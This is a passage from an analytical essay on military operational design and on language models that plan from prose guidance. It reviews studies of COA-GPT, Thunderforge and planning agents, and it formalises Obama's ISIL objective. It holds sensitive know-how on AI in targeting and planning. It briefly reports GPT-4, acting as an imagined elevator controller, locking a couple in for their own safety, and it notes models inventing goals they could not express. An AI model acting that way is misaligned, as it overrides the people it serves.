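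| Operational conditions | What has to be true at each stage, and which signs would show that the enemy differs from the one in the plan |
| Forms of function | Which tasks units should carry out, including tasks that doctrine doesn't contain |

In each discussion, the staff set its view of its own side against its view of the rival and tried to combine the two. The next discussion started from the result. The staff ended up with a written narrative, a sketch of the maneuver and a conceptual map. Davison recommended a team of four to six officers with a whiteboard and a trained recorder. She warned that the diagram tends to stop being useful once it "becomes a digital product", because people no longer change it.

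Naveh's method treats the end state as a distant aiming point. The staff starts from present conditions, looks for the next feasible step in roughly the right direction, and reconsiders the aim after taking it. Davison argues that people with an ill-defined problem have to clarify the goal while they pursue it, so an end state fixed on the first day would hold them to their least informed guess. (Everett Dolman reached a similar conclusion by asking what victory means between states that go on dealing with each other.)

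Critics raised the same objection to templates. Davison writes that in the 1980s, American intelligence officers could predict what Soviet units would do next by matching the units on a map to Warsaw Pact doctrine. This method was much less useful against insurgents in Iraq, who had no such manual. *Frame Reflection* (2013) similarly criticizes American generals there for treating the years after the invasion as a continuation of conventional warfare and ignoring the possibility of an insurgency.

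Naveh regarded force partly as a way to ask questions and disprove hypotheses, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of wicked problems. Another of Rittel and Webber's ten properties is that every attempt counts, because nobody can undo it and start again. An attack that tests a theory about the enemy also kills people and changes the enemy, so the next attack tests a different opponent.

### The dispute over Lebanon

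In July and August 2006 Israel fought a 34-day war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia party and militia, and failed to stop its rocket fire. That April the Israeli chief of staff, General Dan Halutz, had signed a new doctrine that combined Naveh's ideas with effects-based operations, an American approach that plans backward from the changes a commander wants in the enemy's behavior. Ron Tira, a reserve air force officer, reported that many experienced officers understood no more than half of its 170 pages.

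Vego (2009), in *A Case Against Systemic Operational Design*, calls Naveh's method a major cause of the failure, though not the only one. He describes orders that told units to "render the enemy incoherent" or make the enemy feel "chased down". A battalion commander can't tell from such an order what to do or whether it is working. Przybyło, who interviewed senior Israeli commanders, also considers the method one of many causes and calls it ambiguous and badly structured.

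In the method's defense, Huba Wass de Czege, a retired American general, claimed that Israel's new military leaders had rejected it in early 2006, shelved the plans based on it and retired its supporters. According to Small Wars Journal's *CSI Interview* (2008), Naveh blamed Halutz and most of the general staff, who he said had not understood the doctrine. These accounts seem to conflict, because Naveh also said that his theory was the core of the document Halutz signed.

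But they can both be true. Vego notes that Naveh and his codirector ran the institute only until the spring of 2006, about when Halutz signed. The army may have kept the vocabulary but lost the people who could explain it. That would partly excuse the theory, but an army needs a doctrine that still works after its inventor leaves.

Other explanations don't involve the method. Lambeth (2012) blames decisions at the highest level, including initial goals that no acceptable mix of force could have achieved. The Strategy Bridge's *Thinking Critically* likewise holds that strategic errors matter much more than planning errors. Israeli ground troops had also spent years policing the West Bank and Gaza, and some tank crews had hardly trained on their vehicles.

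The confusing orders are fairly good evidence against the way Israel introduced the method, but weak evidence that a clearer doctrine would have won the war, since a clear order to stop the rockets from the air would have failed too. Israel also didn't give up on design for good. A document by the IDF (2015) presents it as a learning process for the chief of staff and major commanders, which then directs planning, so battalions don't have to use it.

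### Mattis and the predictable enemy

Jim Mattis, who headed U.S. Joint Forces Command in 2008, drew a different lesson from Lebanon. His command developed concepts and training for all the services. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he announced that it would stop using or promoting the effects-based approach, "effective immediately".

Supporters of that approach had modeled an enemy as a system of linked nodes and tried to predict how damage to one would spread to the rest. Mattis accepted this for what he called closed systems, such as power grids and railways, where an engineer can work out which districts will lose power if a substation fails. No one can calculate a government's response this way, because its members have imagination and will and are trying to surprise their attacker. Mattis thought the approach assumed an unachievable level of predictability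 and required impossible knowledge of the enemy. It also led headquarters to keep demanding more data.

Vego's evidence from Lebanon is weak. He quotes Tira's complaint that thousands of officers couldn't understand the effects-based terminology, but Tira was describing the whole Israeli doctrine, including the parts Naveh inspired. Vego also uses that doctrine's vocabulary against Naveh. Because the doctrine mixed effects-based ideas with Naveh's, its failure can't show which were at fault.

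The effects-based approach also had defenders. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argued that the concept was sound but people had applied it badly. The Air Force never dropped it, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* reported that a forthcoming doctrine document would strongly support it.

Mattis's objection is narrower than Rittel and Webber's. In the formal version of Lykke's model, it concerns the adversary's response $r(w)$ and the probability that a way will work. Mattis didn't doubt that commanders could state the end. He wanted "clear articulation of ends, ways, and means", and eight years later he was still defending clearly defined end states. A program could partly meet his objection by planning for many possible responses and checking its predictions often. Rittel and Webber's objection would remain, because they also doubt the goal and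 the description of the problem.

### How design became a procedure

The method reached the U.S. Army through its School of Advanced Military Studies. *Art of Design* (2019), published by the school, dates their informal relationship with Naveh to the mid-1990s, and Naveh later worked there as a consultant. A 2008 Army pamphlet on campaign design adapted his ideas, and the Army's 2010 field manual on planning, FM 5-0, included a chapter on design. Since 2012 the Army has called its version Army Design Methodology. It has much the same three steps as the Air Force's version of operational design, plus an instruction to reframe if events call for it.

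Mattis supported the change, though he did not want to abolish planning. In his October 2009 vision for joint design he complained that staffs used standard procedures mechanically, and wrote that "planning is incomplete without design". The Joint Staff's *Planner's Handbook for Operational Design* (2011) applied this view by placing design within the existing joint planning process, mostly near the start.

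Much of what made Naveh's method unusual disappeared on the way:

| | Naveh's method | American versions |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | A distant aiming point | A "desired end state" that the approach should create (2011 handbook) |
| The problem | Open to argument throughout | A problem statement that a superior approves (2008 pamphlet) |
| Main products | A narrative, a sketch and a conceptual map | A mission statement, commander's intent and guidance for planners |
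| Changing the frame | The purpose of the whole process | A listed item, "describe requirements for reframing" (2008 pamphlet) |

The 2008 pamphlet's problem framing alone has nine steps, from establishing the strategic context to obtaining approval. The method's admirers began some of the conversion into standard procedure. Davison proposed turning the discourse about the rival into an intelligence estimate, which staffs already wrote, and dropping the seventh discourse because ordinary planning covered it.

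Writing as an insider in *Self Disruption*, Graicer (2017) says the method is established in almost every self-respecting military institution, but regards many versions as poor copies. Graicer compares the result to the telephone game, in which a message changes each time someone passes it on.

Reilly argues the opposite, that discussion fails without structure. His cautionary example is General George McClellan, who led the Union army against Richmond in 1862. McClellan believed that 115,000 Confederates faced him outside Washington when there were fewer than 45,000, and he kept waiting for reinforcements. Reilly blames excessive analysis and poor risk assessment. But a structured procedure would also have advised caution if it had started from the estimate of 115,000, so the case supports better scouting at least as much as it supports structure.

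Some return to procedure was probably unavoidable, because an army has thousands of planners who change jobs every few years, and most of them will never study under Naveh. Having a general approve the problem statement does more damage, because officers then have a good reason not to reopen it.

### Vego's objections

Vego wrote his article to stop American doctrine from following Israel's. The design movement's language is the easiest part for him to criticize. Naveh has staffs ask about the "propensity of things" and the "flow of reality", and he said the method was not for "ordinary mortals". Even Davison wanted her design team to translate the questions once they had enough practice. Vego adds that an army with one vocabulary for design and another for planning will misunderstand its own orders.

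He also attacks the theory. Some scholars consider general systems theory a pseudoscience, and Vego thinks Naveh read it into Soviet writers of the 1920s and 1930s who never used its terms. He may well be right about the history. But an idea with dubious origins can still be correct, and Rittel and Webber's argument doesn't depend on what Soviet generals meant.

Vego's objection to forward planning is more relevant here. He insists that planners should start with what they must ultimately accomplish and work backward, and that traditional staffs already reconsider their objectives when the situation changes drastically. Working backward is good advice for a war with a clear aim, but it relies on a desired end state "as expressed in the guidance issued by the political leadership". Admiral Cooper's staff were drafting theories of victory because they had no such end state.

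Vego's remaining complaint is that there is no evidence that the method has succeeded outside Israel. Supporters of design could answer him by taking several staffs, training half of them in the method, giving them all the same crisis, and having outsiders judge the plans. Without such a comparison, the case for design rests mainly on the failures of conventional planning, which have other causes too.

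### What a planner can't find inside its frame

The movement's central argument survives without Naveh's vocabulary. A frame is a chosen way of describing a problem, which fixes what counts as relevant and what counts as success. For a planning program it has four parts:

$$f = (d_f,\ A_f,\ T_f,\ G_f)$$

Here $d_f$ turns the real situation into a list of facts, $A_f$ is the set of available actions, $T_f$ predicts what each action will lead to, and $G_f$ is the goal test. Suppose two real situations, $x$ and $y$, look the same in this description:

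$$d_f(x) = d_f(y)$$

The program will then produce the same plan for $x$ and $y$, even if that plan works in $x$ and is a disaster in $y$. Searching for longer doesn't help, because the program's input doesn't distinguish $x$ from $y$.

Naveh's own reading of Hezbollah shows how this could happen. He argued that the group didn't expect to destroy Israel but needed the fight to justify being both a Lebanese political party and a private army, especially after Israeli troops left Lebanon in 2000 and Syrian troops left later. If Hezbollah is trying to wear Israel down, destroying its launchers weakens it. But if Naveh is right, heavy bombing may strengthen it by giving other Lebanese a reason to let it keep its weapons. A program whose only facts are the numbers of launchers, rockets and fighters would produce the same plan in both cases.

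A frame can also leave out actions. In 2002 Israeli troops in the Palestinian city of Nablus avoided booby-trapped alleys by breaking through the walls between houses. Their commander explained this in Naveh's terms, as a new interpretation of the alley, though soldiers had used the tactic in earlier wars without any such theory. A route planner that knows only streets could prove that every street is deadly, but it could never propose going through a wall. If somebody adds walls to its map but not the families behind them, it will choose routes through homes far too readily.

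This differs from McClellan's mistake, because he was right to consider the enemy's numbers but had the wrong estimate. A better spy could have corrected that estimate without changing anything else, but wouldn't have reported a fact that nobody had asked about.

A program can still learn something about its frame from inside, because the predictions in $T_f$ can fail. If it predicts that two weeks of bombing will halve the rocket fire and the fire continues, it has evidence that something is wrong. The goal test can't fail in this way, because no observation contradicts a goal. In *Beyond the Pale*, Zweibelson describes learning in modern military institutions as "single-loop", which means correcting one's actions without questioning one's aims, as a thermostat does when it keeps an empty house at its set temperature.

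### Comparing several frames

A program could hold several frames at once and shift its confidence between them as reports arrive. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

$$\Pr(f \mid o) = \frac{\Pr(o \mid f)\,\Pr(f)}{\sum_{g} \Pr(o \mid g)\,\Pr(g)}$$

The left side is the probability of frame $f$ after observation $o$, and the sum on the right runs over all the frames in the program. An example for Lebanon, with invented numbers, uses two frames. In the "arsenal" frame, bombing has an 80 percent chance of halving the rocket fire within two weeks. In the "legitimacy" frame, which follows Naveh, the chance is 30 percent. The program starts with a probability of 50 percent for each frame. If the fire hasn't halved after two weeks, the probability of the legitimacy frame rises to $0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2)$, or 78 percent.

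That is an improvement on a program with one frame, which could only recommend more bombing. The answer still depends on which frames are on the list. Hezbollah had hidden its weapons in hundreds of bunkers, some 40 meters deep, so the fire might have continued for reasons that had nothing to do with Lebanese politics. If a "bunkers" frame that gives the fire a 90 percent chance of continuing is added, and all three frames start with equal probability, the legitimacy frame ends at 39 percent. The probabilities of the listed frames always add up to 1, even when the right frame is missing, so the program should also raise an alarm when every frame predicted badly.

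A staff can supply the missing frames by arguing at a whiteboard or, as researchers in Japan have done, by asking a language model for rival frames. Either way, the longer list is still a kind of frame and has its own blind spots. Human design teams have this problem too, because they can only consider the ideas their members bring. Naveh's argument therefore supports letting outsiders add to the list, but it doesn't show that machines are uniquely unable to plan.

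Evidence also can't settle which frame has the right goal. Suppose success means fewer rockets in the arsenal frame and less Lebanese support for Hezbollah's weapons in the legitimacy frame. An invasion might achieve the first but not the second. Bayes' rule can help decide what causes what, but not which result the government should want.

The program can still plan separately within each frame, identify any first step that all the plans share, and find the observation that would best distinguish the frames. If the rocket fire hasn't fallen after two weeks, the program should warn the cabinet as well as the officers choosing targets, because those officers can change the targets but not the aim.

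## Language models that plan from prose guidance

Planning programs such as FOX-GA and CADET couldn't start until someone had put the mission into a form they could process. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies, can start from the directive as written. A formal version can still be useful, because the model's output may not show which meaning of a word like "eliminate" the plan is based on.

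### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), an early system from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a militarized version of the video game StarCraft II. The model's standing instructions included short excerpts from doctrine on forms of attack and defense. The user then added the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every unit's type and position. Some runs also included a satellite image with the forces marked.

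In the test scenario, the mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective called Lion East. The model returned a plan with a name, a short explanation and one command for each unit. The model could order a unit to move to a point and fight whatever it met, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The user could then ask for changes in ordinary English.

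Goecks and Waytowich gave the same two rounds of feedback every time, to keep the comparison fair. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second gave one bridge to the scout unit and sent everything else, apart from the aviation, toward the enemy's artillery in two groups. They tested five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. The score was

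$$10\,(c + e - b - f)$$

where $c$ is the number of friendly units that crossed a bridge, $e$ the number of enemy units destroyed, $b$ the number of retreats back over a bridge and $f$ the number of friendly units lost.

Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier systems that had learned the scenario by trial and error, the best of which needed 112,000 simulated battles. With feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. It lost more friendly units than the earlier systems did, possibly because each unit kept its first order for the whole battle, while the expert and the earlier systems could issue new orders throughout.

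This is an impressive result for a model with no training on the scenario. Goecks and Waytowich also conclude that the plans matched the commander's intent, but the test is weak evidence for that. The feedback consisted of tasks, one of them with map coordinates, so the model had to follow instructions but not work out their purpose. The scoring formula also left out part of the prose guidance, because it had no term for seizing Lion East, which was the point of the mission. A unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed one enemy unit and was then lost still added 10 points.

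### Thunderforge and the 36 percent

Military headquarters have since begun using language models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven system in the Iran war.

Thunderforge is the Pentagon's main attempt to build such models into joint planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, with Microsoft supplying language models and Anduril a software platform. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reports that the military wanted summaries of large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, and automated wargames that compare courses of action. The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to receive the system first, and their expected uses included allocating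 resources across a whole theater. That task is much closer to political priorities than anything in the StarCraft scenario, because someone has to decide which aims get the resources.

The best-known figure about its performance comes from Scale AI's marketing. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI eBook, reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. It attributes the result to an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Scale AI's advertisement for the eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, claims more broadly that the software cuts "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 percent.

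Mission analysis is only one step in planning. If it takes a quarter of the total time, cutting it by 36 percent shortens the whole process by 9 percent. The 36 percent figure is plausible, but it comes from an advertiser, and without the tester's name or method, outsiders cannot tell which claim is right or how the graders judged quality.

### Fourteen students against two

A small experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College is much better documented. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Skyler Kepley, a student, describes it. Fourteen students carried out a mission analysis in the usual way while two others built AI agents to do the same job. Each agent was a language model with its own instructions and documents. One worked through the order and the doctrine, a second handled intelligence, a third combined their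 results into problem and mission statements, and a fourth wrote the slides.

| | 14-student staff | Two students with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 5 hours | 2 hours, half of it spent setting up the agents |
| Problem and mission statements | Sometimes wordy | Clearer and more concise |
| Maps and diagrams | Included | Missing, though the agents described them in words |
| Risk assessment | Included | Missing |

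The difference in labor is larger than the difference in time, at about 70 person-hours for the human staff and 4 for the agents. The comparison slightly overstates the agents' advantage because the human staff's time included half an hour of rehearsals.

Weist and Kepley report that the agents' briefing was 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding slides that depended on visuals. On their scale, 100 percent means an exact match with the human briefing. This is an odd way to measure quality, since a mission statement that improved on the students' version would score below 100 percent. Weist and Kepley report one trial and don't say who did the rating.

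The paper attributes the missing risk assessment to gaps in the agents' instructions. But the first agent was supposed to identify risks, so the material may have been lost as it passed between agents. The agent that wrote the slides saw only the other agents' output, never the original order. Military headquarters lose parts of a political aim in much the same way when each one rewords the guidance from the level above.

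The clearer mission statements are harder to evaluate. Clarity is useful if the order had one meaning and the students expressed it badly. If the order was ambiguous, a concise statement may just give one possible meaning, with no sign that there were others. Weist and Kepley acknowledge this danger, noting that a well-structured product can hide trade-offs that a human staff would expose by arguing. They expect human review to catch the problem, but a reviewer would have to compare the statement with the original order to find any meanings that were left out.

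### Tidy frames at U.S. Forces Japan

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner, saw planners at U.S. Forces Japan use language models to help write a campaign plan, which he describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026). The planners mostly used Claude Sonnet through Maven on classified networks, and also tried Ask Sage, a service that offers several companies' models.

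The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. These responsibilities come from different authorities and have different measures of success. When the planners used models to define the command's roles, missions and functions, each result grouped the tasks neatly and came with a plausible explanation. Each also got something different wrong, usually because it treated one role as support for another. A result organized around readiness, for example, might treat talks with the Japanese government as support for military operations, which would be wrong whenever the talks were the main job.

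Denzel blames a mismatch between doctrine and the mission. Objectives, lines of operation and decisive points work best when a mission has one dominant logic. A model will apply them even to a mission that has several and obscure whatever doesn't fit, and the commander and staff may never find out.

The failures were still useful for diagnosis. The models could produce rival frames with almost no effort, so the planners could generate several, find where each one broke down, and ask why. They concluded that the mission had no single logic. They recommended three separate roles to the commander, each with its own missions and functions, instead of choosing the least bad frame. The commander accepted the three roles and could then set priorities within each one independently.

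Denzel thinks the same frames do harm when a staff treats one of them as the answer. Models tend to produce evenly weighted objectives, symmetrical lines of effort and long lists of tasks. A plan like that looks complete, so a commander can approve it without deciding what to give up when resources run short. Denzel has seen staffs treat a model's coherent recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision. Plans used to take so long to write that planners had to dwell on the hard questions, but a model can now produce the finished document before anyone has raised them.

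Equal weights are also a choice, even if nobody made it deliberately. In the earlier example of two plans scored on missiles, the coalition and losses, equal weights favor plan B by 0.67 to 0.60, but a president who cared most about the missiles preferred plan A. A balanced framework would have selected plan B against that president's preference while appearing neutral.

"Priority is not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority," Denzel writes. Planners should therefore show the commander several frames and where each one fails, in a way that others can check afterward. By choosing among them, the commander gives up the comfort of a plan that covers everything and for which nobody can be blamed.

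This is one planner's account of largely classified work, so outsiders can't count how often the models produced balanced plans or see what the planners asked for. Denzel argues that tighter prompts can't fix the problem. A prompt could surely make a model rank the objectives, but the ranking wouldn't have the commander's authority, so Denzel's deeper point would still hold. The three independent roles in the solution in Japan work well until two of them need the same people or money. Somebody then has to rank the roles, and the solution left that choice open.

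### Translating prose for a conventional planner

A staff can also use a language model only to translate the problem into a formal language. A conventional planning program then solves the problem, and officers can read exactly what goal the program received.

The usual language for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain file defines the possible facts and actions. A problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. It sometimes also includes a metric, which scores plans by a quantity they should minimize, such as time or fuel.

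A planning file can be grammatical and still misstate the directive it translates. If the directive covers missiles and ships but the file mentions only ships, the planner will return a valid plan that omits the missiles. Researchers therefore have to check separately that the file parses and that it matches the directive's meaning.

Weaker models do far better on the grammar of temporal logic (the $F$ and $G$ notation) than on meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes a set of translation aids that raised the share of valid formulas from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10 to 93 percent, but the share with the right meaning only from 7 to 39 percent. GPT-4o, a more capable model, had a similar problem in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026). After it saw examples, 78 percent of its formulas were valid but only 15 percent were correct, mainly because it used names for facts that didn't match the ones supplied.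 A military version of this mistake would be a rule about "hostile vessels" in a system that records only "surface contacts". *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found the same weakness in specialized translation systems.

Newer models have closed much of this gap on simple problems. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites results on Planetarium, a set of PDDL puzzles about things like stacking blocks, in which over 96 percent of translations were grammatical but at most 34 percent were correct. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested more recent models on Planetarium and on harder problems that involve time or quantities:

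| Problems | Model | Passes every automatic check | Matches the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium puzzles | GPT-5.5 | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Planetarium puzzles | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Time and quantities | GPT-5.5 | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Time and quantities | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The last two rows exaggerate the failures because they use a stricter test. For the puzzles, a file "matches" if it is equivalent in meaning to the reference. For the harder problems, it had to contain the same objects, facts and metric as the reference, so a fair translation could fail. The stricter test probably doesn't account for all the failures, since between 77 and 97 percent of the two models' puzzle files also passed it. The errors that Rosa and colleagues found included missing or incorrect metrics, and in a war plan the metric would express the priorities.

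Rosa and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini, a small and older model, check each translation against the text. When they inspected 24 of the results, they agreed with the checker on 13, barely more than random guessing would give. It had accepted three bad translations and rejected eight good ones. A stronger model might do better.

Unlike political guidance, most of these texts were already close to the structure of the formal file. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used looser wording. Employees of a software company wrote 90 goals as instructions for testing video games and similar tasks. Most of the employees had not seen the formal model and had no experience with PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the facts available, and the right response was to report that. Six models from 2025 handled between 92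 and 96 percent of the goals correctly, and one of the 540 responses had a syntax error.

With an earlier version of the prompt, the models wrote formal goals for many requests that the language couldn't express. Balyo and colleagues reduced these errors by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, including that it was too ambiguous. Even then, each model invented a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests. "A stable neighbor" could easily be inexpressible too, so a military translator would need both an instruction to refuse such goals and someone to check that it does.

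Rules with exceptions are another weak point. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with each model translating each requirement five times. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on the first attempt 83 percent of the time, and only 2 of the 450 formulas had incorrect syntax. But across all six models, only 17 percent of translations were correct for a requirement that let operators override a system except under two conditions.

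The same mistake in a rule of engagement would be dangerous. Take "strikes are allowed except near hospitals", with $p$ for "a strike is allowed" and $h$ for "the target is near a hospital". In temporal logic, $G$ means "always". The models tended to write something like the first formula below, when the prohibition is in the second:

$$G(\neg h \Rightarrow p) \qquad\qquad G(h \Rightarrow \neg p)$$

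The first allows strikes away from hospitals but doesn't restrict strikes near them. It looks right at a glance, but a program that used it would treat a hospital as an acceptable target.

### What a model can infer

Supporters of language models can argue that formal translation solves a problem that better models will remove. A good staff officer knows what a commander would want without hearing every detail, and a model has been trained on enough text about the world to do something similar. Its plan would probably include the passport that the travel program left in the drawer, and might leave a hospital's fuel depot alone without a rule to protect it. This is progress over a conventional planner, and the results of Balyo and colleagues support it, because the models in their study correctly interpreted informal requests from people who didn't know the notation.

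But an expert could recognize the correct meaning of each of their expressible goals, while political guidance sometimes has no correct meaning yet. If a president hasn't decided whether a few inspected centrifuges are acceptable, neither an officer nor a model can infer the answer. A good officer would notice the gap and ask, but none of these experiments tests whether a model planning from a directive would do the same.

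Broad rules can also lead a model to confident inferences that nobody wanted. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When a passenger said the city was in lockdown because of a virus, GPT-4 shut a couple in the elevator for their own safety. It later let them out, on the grounds that confinement might do more harm than good. Both decisions followed from a reading of "harm", but the rule didn't specify which harms counted for more.

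One way to test whether a text has a settled meaning is to give it to a model several times and compare the answers. The military evidence from such tests is old. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five models gave answers to the same crisis that differed in substance as well as wording. The answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, which suggests that models respond less consistently to broad guidance. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) reported milder inconsistency in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, where Microsoft's Copilot gave different suggestions on another day.

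More recent work outside the military has had similar results. A study by He and colleagues found that models disagree about whether someone has complied with a written rule. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also found that models' judgments of the ordinary meaning of legal terms were unstable. When Newcomb and Ochoa compared pairs of formulas that GPT 5.2 had written for the same requirement, only 37 percent of the pairs had the same form. The most consistent model reached 67 percent. Some of the differences were harmless, because GPT 5.2 often wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

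He et al. could make the judgments more consistent by revising ambiguous rules or by telling the models how to interpret them. Both methods are useful, and both involve writing down more of the specification.

Consistency has its own danger, because a model that always picks the same meaning can hide the fact that there was a choice. Suppose a directive has two defensible readings and a model adopts the first in 80 percent of runs. The chance that a staff sees both readings in five runs is

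$$1 - 0.8^5 - 0.2^5 \approx 0.67$$

If a newer model adopts the first reading 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to 23 percent. The directive is just as ambiguous, but the staff is much less likely to find out. It is better to ask the model directly for every reading that would change the plan, although the list could be incomplete.

### Contesting a reading

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to models settling contested terms by themselves. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and the model returns one without anyone deliberating about the choice. The model may also substitute its own values for the user's and present the result as neutral.

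Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model's habits in settling ambiguous words affect far more users than a person's do, and that users often treat its polished reply as final. Staff officers also settle ambiguous words, and nobody can inspect their thinking either. But when an institution interprets a rule, it usually has a procedure, a named author and a way to appeal, all of which a model's reading typically lacks. A colonel who thinks "eliminate" includes the factories has to defend that view to other colonels, while the same assumption in a generated plan may never be discussed. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, and they accept that models must often choose one meaning to be useful.

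A staff can inspect an implicit specification by asking the model how it interpreted "eliminate", or by changing the stated purpose and seeing whether the plan changes. The second test is more reliable, because the answer to the first is just more text from the same model, and the plan may not follow it. A conventional planner that works from a translated file gets its goal only from that file, so officers can read the file to see the goal the program will plan for.

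The file, like any exact aim, can split a coalition, a risk Gur-Arieh and colleagues also raise. A model's hidden assumption can split one too, but with a file the members can at least see what they disagree about.

Most officers can't read temporal logic, so they also need a way to check the file. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formulas in plain English, which helped with difficult cases. But if a model misinterprets the text, its explanation may not match the formula it wrote. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend a program called ltl2timeline, which draws a timeline directly from the formula. For the faulty rule about hospitals, the timeline should show strikes as unrestricted whenever the target is near a hospital, so an officer could object without knowing temporal logic.

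## One political aim translated step by step

The translation of a political aim is much harder to check when the aim's author left its meaning open than a formal rule about hospitals, which the officer checking it already understands. President Obama announced such an aim on 10 September 2014 for the Islamic State (also called ISIL or ISIS), the jihadist group that had captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, three months earlier. His objective, according to the White House's *Statement by the President on ISIL*, was to "degrade, and ultimately destroy, ISIL through a comprehensive and sustained counterterrorism strategy".

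The government also published its lines of effort, and inspectors general have reported to Congress on the campaign since then, so readers can compare each formal version with events. The formal versions below are illustrative. No official wrote them, and another translator could choose differently. A classified plan may have answered some of the questions the public documents leave open.

### From the sentence to end-state conditions

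The sentence contains two aims and a method. Let $c$ be the group's capability, $c_0$ its capability on the night of the speech, and $d$ the condition "the group is destroyed". In temporal notation the aims are

$$F\,(c < c_0) \;\land\; F\,G\,d$$

As in the Iran war, "degrade" requires very little. Any net loss of capability would do, even if the group recovered a month later.

"Ultimately" becomes $F$, which has no date, so no record could show that the campaign had failed. A program that minimizes risk to American forces could postpone the hard operations indefinitely without violating the formula. A year later the administration still named no date, and the White House's *Leaders' Summit to Counter ISIL and Violent Extremism* (2015) described a long-term struggle that "will not be won quickly". Obama had good reasons not to promise a date, but a program would still need a rule for weighing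 delay against losses. Without one, it can't choose between destroying the group in three years with heavy losses and in ten with light ones.

"Destroy" has at least three meanings:

- $d_1$, the army: the group holds no populated territory in Iraq or Syria.
- $d_2$, the organization: no leadership directs fighters there.
- $d_3$, the idea: nobody anywhere fights in the group's name.

The speech contains some support for each. Obama spoke of driving the terrorists from Sunni lands, of taking out ISIL "wherever they exist", and of countering its "warped ideology". He also said "we can't erase every trace of evil from the world", which makes $d_3$ an unlikely goal. And he cited Yemen and Somalia as places where the same approach had worked for years, although al-Qaeda's affiliates were still fighting in both. By that standard, success might only mean keeping a group weak.

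A White House fact sheet from the same day, *Strategy to Counter the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL)*, gives the purpose as making sure the group is "no longer a threat" to Iraq, the region, the United States and its partners. This adds another test, $d_4$. A group that survived but was harmless would pass it, while a group that had no territory but still had a few skilled bomb makers would fail.

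Obama also set a limit on the means, saying that the campaign "will not involve American combat troops fighting on foreign soil". If $b$ means that such troops are fighting, the limit is $G\,\neg b$. This limit is missing from both the objective sentence and the fact sheet, which mentions only 475 more service members and some special operations trainers. A program given only those two texts could propose an invasion, which might well have been the fastest way to retake Mosul.

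Even with the limit included, someone has to define "combat". American special forces carried out the October 2019 raid in Syria in which the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, blew himself up. Whether the raid broke the limit depends on whether it counts as combat.

| Original words | Formal version | What it drops | Could a planner exploit the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Degrade" | $F\,(c < c_0)$ | How far, and for how long | Yes, by stopping after a small loss |
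| "Ultimately" | $F$ | Any date or price on delay | Yes, by postponing the hard operations |
| "Destroy" | $G\,d_1$ | The organization and the idea | Yes, by clearing towns and ignoring hidden cells |
| No American combat troops | $G\,\neg b$ | What counts as combat | Yes, by calling soldiers advisers |

### From the conditions to nine lines of effort

The fact sheet lists nine "core elements". By November 2015 they had become "lines of effort", the term used in Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. “Whole of Government Comprehensive Strategy’s” Nine Lines of Effort* (2015). Each needs an objective that a program could test:

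| Line of effort | Illustrative objective |
|---|---|
| Supporting effective governance in Iraq | $o_1$: all of Iraq's main communities support the government |
| Denying safe haven | $o_2$: the group controls no populated place |
| Building partner capacity | $o_3$: local forces can hold the ground alone |
| Enhancing intelligence | $o_4$: analysts know the group's leaders, plans and strength |
| Disrupting finances | $o_5$: its income stays below a limit |
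| Exposing its true nature | $o_6$: few Muslims accept its religious claims |
| Disrupting the flow of foreign fighters | $o_7$: few recruits arrive from abroad |
| Protecting the homeland | $o_8$: the group causes no attack in the United States |
| Humanitarian support | $o_9$: displaced people get the aid they need |

If $A$ stands for the planners' assumptions, the strategy rests on the claim

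$$A \land o_1 \land o_2 \land \dots \land o_9 \Rightarrow F\,G\,d$$

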